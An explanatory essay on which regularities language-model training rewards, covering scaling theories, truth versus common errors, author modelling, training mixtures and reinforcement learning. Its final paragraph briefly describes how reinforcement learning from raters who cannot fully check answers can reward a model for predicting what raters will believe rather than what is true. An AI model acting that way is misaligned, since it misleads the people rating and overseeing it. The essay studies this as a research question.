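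The gradient can also average zero when there is still a pattern to learn. Suppose half of the writers are British and choose "but" 70% of the time, and the other half are American and choose it 50% of the time. A model that always predicts 60% has an average gradient of zero, but the gradient is −0.1 on British texts and +0.1 on American ones. Training therefore gives a consistent update to any part of the network that responds differently to the two groups. Using this difference can reduce the model's loss by 0.03 bits per choice.

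Pressure towards author modelling comes from differences between writers that show in the context but that the model doesn't use yet. Differences in the facts create pressure in the same way. High text entropy doesn't create this pressure by itself.

### Frequency, saving and cost

How strongly training rewards a particular piece of knowledge depends on how often it helps, how much it saves each time, and how much of the model's capacity it takes up:

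marginal pressure = frequency × saving / cost

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the three factors trade off.

| What the model could learn | Share of tokens it helps with | Saving each time (nats) | Storage (bits) | Marginal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as the year a museum opened | 1 in 10⁸ | 6 | 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A habit of a genre, such as how recipes phrase instructions | 1 in 10⁴ | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
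| One blogger's favourite expression | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 0.5 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

The genre habit lowers the average loss 33 times as much as the fact does, but it takes 50 times as much storage, so the fact lowers the loss slightly more per bit stored. If the habit took only 500 bits, it would overtake the fact. Both lower the loss hundreds of times as much per bit as the blogger's expression does.

It comes last because so few texts contain it, not because it concerns an author. If a fact about the blogger's village came up once in 10¹¹ tokens, and saved as much and took as much storage as the museum's opening year, its marginal pressure would be only 3 × 10⁻¹². The habits of an author whom thousands of people quote could be well worth storing. The reward for learning a regularity depends on how widely texts share it, whether it concerns the world or the people who write.

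A model can also predict the blogger's expression better without storing it, if it has learned to notice when a writer repeats phrases. Suppose this skill takes 10,000 bits but saves 0.1 nats on one token in a thousand, whoever is writing. Its marginal pressure is then 10⁻⁸, three times that of the museum fact. Training therefore rewards learning to infer a writer's habits from the context far more than remembering those of particular obscure writers. The same applies to private facts, such as a sister's name the writer mentioned two pages earlier.

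Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling laws on a simpler version of this idea. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. Every quantum takes the same capacity and saves the same amount each time, so a well-trained model learns the most frequent ones first. The frequency of the kth quantum follows a power law:

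pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n quanta still has reducible loss on predictions that require the rest. The total frequency of the unlearned quanta is roughly proportional to n^−α, and so is the reducible loss. If each quantum takes a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, which gives the familiar power law relating loss to model size.

Late gains come from learning very many quanta that each help very rarely. With α = 0.25, making a model ten times larger removes 44% of its reducible loss, which is in the middle of the range from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fits. To halve its reducible loss, a model must know 16 times as many quanta as before, and the last one it learns helps 1/32 as often as the last one it knew before.

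Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset with 500 separate tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each task fairly suddenly, but its average loss fell smoothly. They also measured the Pythia models' loss on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text from the Pile. For most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than all at once. They suggest that several quanta contribute to predicting such a token. If so, it would also be hard to label the token's loss as fact or style.

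They also found that losses near zero were by far the most common, while tokens with a loss of about 5 to 10 bits made up most of the total loss. Many of those tokens, however, may be inherently unpredictable.

The theory underestimates the exponent for data. If the exponent for parameters is α, it should be α/(α+1) for data. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws give 0.076 for parameters, which would imply 0.071 for data, but the measured value is 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Real models seem to learn rare things faster than the theory predicts, perhaps because what they already know makes related things easier to learn.

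### Which distinctions are worth making

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, calculates what a model loses by treating different situations alike. The calculation starts with a set of possible states of the world and an encoding that merges some of them. The lowest loss possible with that encoding is

loss = entropy given the true state + average divergence within the merged groups

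The first term is the loss of a predictor given both the context and the true state. The second is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities differ between the states in a group. In the example with British and American writers, this second term is the extra loss of 0.03 bits per choice that results from the model treating them alike.

The second term is zero only if the merged states lead to the same predictions in practically every context in the training text. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for distinguishing two states if no text depends on the difference, however important that difference is. Dalla Riva's states of the world include cultural ones, so the result applies equally to beliefs and physical facts. For example, the popularity of a myth about the brain counts as much as how the brain works.

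Dalla Riva then adds a price β for every bit of information that the encoding keeps. Splitting a merged group into two parts is worthwhile only if

average divergence > β · h(λ)

where λ is the first part's share of the group and h(λ) = −λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ). With equal numbers of British and American writers, h(λ) is 1 bit. If the choice between "but" and "however" comes up at one token in a hundred, the average divergence is 0.0003 bits, so the distinction pays only if β is below 0.0003. As β rises, the first distinction to go is the one with the lowest ratio of divergence to cost. This ratio plays much the same role as marginal pressure, although real training has no explicit β.

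The tests used translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with the language of the text as the "state of the world". In exact calculations, the languages merged as the inequality predicts for the *Commedia*, but deviated from the prediction at one step for the *Manifesto*. This supports the mathematics, but nearly every sentence reveals its language, while most facts about the world rarely affect a text.

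### Whether the truth is cheaper to store

One argument is that marginal pressure favours the truth in particular. Suppose a thousand pages say when a museum opened. 950 of them give the correct year, 1868, and the other 50 contain scattered errors. Storing the correct year once helps the model predict 950 pages, while storing any one of the wrong years helps on only one or two. The model can account for the errors with one general rule, that one writer in twenty gets a date wrong. On this view, a model stores the truth once and treats each author's beliefs as small deviations from it.

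But many texts repeat the same errors. The myth that people use ten percent of their brains appears so often that storing it helps a model predict text as much as storing the truth does. We can therefore conclude from the argument only that models store what many people write.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared scattered and consistent errors directly. Krestnikov trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, with one correct and one wrong solution for each. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then calculated the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%.

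When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59%. Three smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they gave some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. When the errors followed a consistent rule, all four models scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when the solutions had equal lengths. These results suggest that the models favoured correct solutions, if at all, only when the errors were random.

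The scoring method matters a great deal. Many studies compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, and on that measure the 86-million-parameter model rated the correct solution as more likely 87% of the time. But if a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and ten wrong answers 5% each, the right answer would rank first in every comparison even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies.

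Krestnikov's results don't show that the amount of storage a false rule needs explains the 59%. If it did, the correct solution's share of the probability should rise when the false rule needs more storage. Instead, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3% as the number of constants in the false rule increased from 1 to 64. The rule with one constant was perfectly consistent, and the model still gave the correct solution more probability, so consistency doesn't always make a false rule as likely as the truth.

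In this experiment, a preference for the truth raises the loss. Half of the training solutions are wrong, so the best prediction gives the correct solution a probability of 50%. If a model gave it 59% on every problem, its loss on the choice between right and wrong would be about 0.02 nats higher. Storing the truth once may be an efficient way to make predictions, but training still pushes the model to predict errors as often as people make them.

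### Noticing that a text is unreliable

If errors come mostly from certain writers, a model can do better than expecting the same error rate in every text. A text that contains one false statement is more likely to contain another, so a model can lower its loss by tracking whether the text so far has been true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this is why models come to represent truth.

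Their evidence that false statements cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence about false claims, because the label marks events that the article presents as not having happened. If an article truthfully reported that a union called off a strike, the strike would be labelled "certainly false".

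Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial texts that make the argument easier to follow. Each text names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, as in "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the other 1% both are picked at random from 512 possibilities.

A model that knows nothing loses 9 bits on the second attribute. Once it has memorized the facts, it loses about 0.17 bits on average. Of that, 0.09 bits are unavoidable because nobody can predict the random picks. The model can avoid the other 0.08 bits by checking whether the first attribute was correct and, if not, becoming less confident about the second.

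The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data. A linear probe could separate the true texts from the false ones only after about 7,500 batches, around when the model began to give the usual answer a lower probability in false texts. Learning the facts brought by far the larger gain, but after that, the only gain left was in recognising unreliable texts. The model needed the facts to recognise these texts, so its author modelling depended on its world modelling.

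The same order appeared when larger transformers learned from simple English sentences. When every artificial text was correct, the trained model developed no such signal, because one would not have reduced its prediction loss. In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that usually goes with the subject, so a myth that most texts repeat would count as true.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. After two true sentences about which languages people speak, the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.5 times as likely as after two false ones. Adding a vector that points from false to true statements in the model's activations tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again. So a large model does respond to errors in the preceding text, at least in lists of simple facts. It may infer that the writer is unreliable,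 or it may just continue a pattern of wrong answers.

### How more data extends a model's reach

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the gains from more training data without dividing knowledge into units. Its theory needs two exponents, β and γ, measured from a collection of texts. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β, and the entropy of the next token given n tokens of context approaches its limit as n^−γ.

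In a collection of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P, so a model can't detect real correlations that are weaker than that. Setting n^−β equal to P^−1/2 gives the greatest distance at which the model can learn to use earlier text:

n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, its remaining reducible loss comes from ignoring what lies beyond it. That loss is proportional to n* to the power −γ, which gives

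reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.34 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.19. For Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.27 and β is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.14. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on different amounts of text. This agreement wasn't guaranteed, because they estimated γ from how the loss of trained models falls with more context rather than with more data.

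With these values of β, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.5 times as much data. The models' predictions from nearby text improved faster than their overall loss, which supports the assumption that distant text is the bottleneck. This also agrees with Scheibner and colleagues' finding that their model's predictions kept improving for longer when it had a long context.

Using more distant context can help a model learn about either the world or the writer. Over a few dozen tokens, the longest range tested, context mostly provides information about grammar and the immediate subject. Over thousands of tokens, it could provide the events of a story, the steps of an argument or the author's habits. Models trained on trillions of tokens should be able to use far more distant context than the models tested, if the theory holds at that scale.

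A power law alone can't show which theory is right. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work in which models trained on random walks through a network also followed power laws, although the data contained no obvious power law.

### Predicting people or borrowing their reasoning

Even if a model learns mostly about the world, it may learn by imitating how people think. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano asks whether a model's most useful thinking helps it predict what people would say, or comes from predicting what they would say.

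Suppose a model has to forecast how a news story will end. It could predict the outcome directly from what it has learned about such events. Or it could predict what a person would write while thinking through the question step by step, and use that person's conclusion. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human reasoning, which help the model reach correct conclusions for the same reason they help people.

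Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects. A model has much tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but writing out human reasoning seemed to him more useful for most practical tasks. A near-perfect predictor would hardly need to copy people's steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models became that accurate, so experiments would have to settle which method works better.

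Marginal pressure is a reason to expect models to copy a lot of human reasoning steps. Steps such as checking a special case or carrying a digit appear in texts on many subjects, so a model that learns one can use it often. The model learns these steps by predicting what people write, but they're useful because they lead to correct conclusions about the world, so they don't fit neatly into either world modelling or author modelling.

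Evidence from today's reasoning models can't answer this question, because reinforcement learning has also shaped how they reason. A fair test would use a base model and events that happened after its training data ended.

The order in which a text presents information also affects what a model has to work out. In the same debate, one commenter argued that a model trained on human chess games would learn only to play like a human. Another replied that if the winner were listed before the moves in each record, a good enough predictor could play better than any person when prompted with a win for White. The first commenter objected that this would still be pattern matching on human games. Training on such records would indeed favour moves that beat human opponents, which may not be the best moves.

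### How the training mixture changes the rewards

Training gives every token the same weight. Another commenter illustrated this with the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model knows the country, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much towards the loss. Developers who care more about some predictions than others therefore have to change the training text.

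How difficult people find a text is a poor guide to its loss. A proof may be hard to follow, but its vocabulary is narrow and each step limits what can come next, so a model that can follow it can predict much of it. A personal blog may be easy to read and still be full of friends' names, sudden tangents and odd expressions that nobody could predict. Suppose a model's total loss is 2,500 bits on a thousand tokens of the blog, with 50 of those bits reducible, and 800 bits on a thousand tokens of proofs, with 200 reducible. The model then has four times as much left to learn from the proofs, even though its total loss on the blog is about three times as high.

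If a developer raises the share of mathematics in the training text from 1% to 10%, every skill that helps only with mathematics is needed ten times as often, and the marginal pressure to learn it rises tenfold. In Michaud and colleagues' theory with α = 0.25, such a skill then comes about six times earlier in the order in which skills are learned, so a model roughly a sixth of the size would learn it. The same change makes bloggers' habits rarer in the text and moves them later in that order.

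A model can learn structure from a small amount of the right text. Dalla Riva trained small models on code in Lisp, a programming language with many brackets, varying how much of the code kept its brackets. The test compared each model's loss on valid code with its loss on the same code with the brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets showed no difference. The loss on valid code was 0.46 lower when 10% of the training code had brackets, and 0.78 lower when all of it did.

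Developers also use models to rewrite web pages in a cleaner style before training on them. Rewriting keeps many of the facts but removes much of what distinguishes one writer from another, such as slips and favourite phrases. Differences between human authors then account for less of the loss, so the model being trained gains less from representing them. It gains a lot from learning the rewriting model's habits, because they appear on every page.

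If the rewriting model makes the same factual mistake on thousands of pages, the next model may well learn it, because the mistake is more like Krestnikov's consistent false rules than the scattered errors of individual writers. Dalla Riva points out that later models must also predict text written by earlier ones, so they may come to represent a world that the earlier models partly made up.

TinyStories, which is entirely machine-written, has a higher scaling exponent than Wikipedia, so its reducible loss falls faster with more data. But its stories also use simple language and plots, so the comparison doesn't show what rewriting ordinary text would do.

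### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning changes what is rewarded more than any change to the mixture of training texts does. When a model trains on mathematical problems with checkable answers, a correct solution earns the same reward whether it uses "thus" or "hence". Uncertainty about wording, which makes up much of the prediction loss, no longer affects the reward, and neither does the ability to predict which mistake a particular writer would make.

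Whether an argument is valid, by contrast, can matter enormously for the reward while barely affecting the prediction of the next token. An author who drops a minus sign usually goes on writing much as before. Dalla Riva gives a formula for how much additional training it takes before a model keeps such cases apart. Let s₀ be how strongly ordinary text separates the two cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s₁ how strongly the additional tasks do. If the model needs a separation of at least ε, the additional tasks must make up more than this share of training:

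(ε − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

With s₀ = 0.001, s₁ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the share is about 4.5%. The formula treats the additional tasks as part of the same mixture, which only roughly describes reinforcement learning, but it shows how a modest amount of further training could teach a model a distinction that ordinary text hardly rewards.

Developers add a similar pressure by building on the models that do best in tests. Dalla Riva simulated this with the Lisp models by letting those with better test results leave more successors. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets in their training text rose from 47% to 89%, although each model still learned only by predicting the next token.

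Reinforcement learning doesn't always reward learning about the world more than learning about the writer. If people rate the answers and can't check them fully, a model can get more reward by predicting what the raters will believe than by working out what is true. In the guarded diamond example, the human simulator answers by predicting what people will believe.
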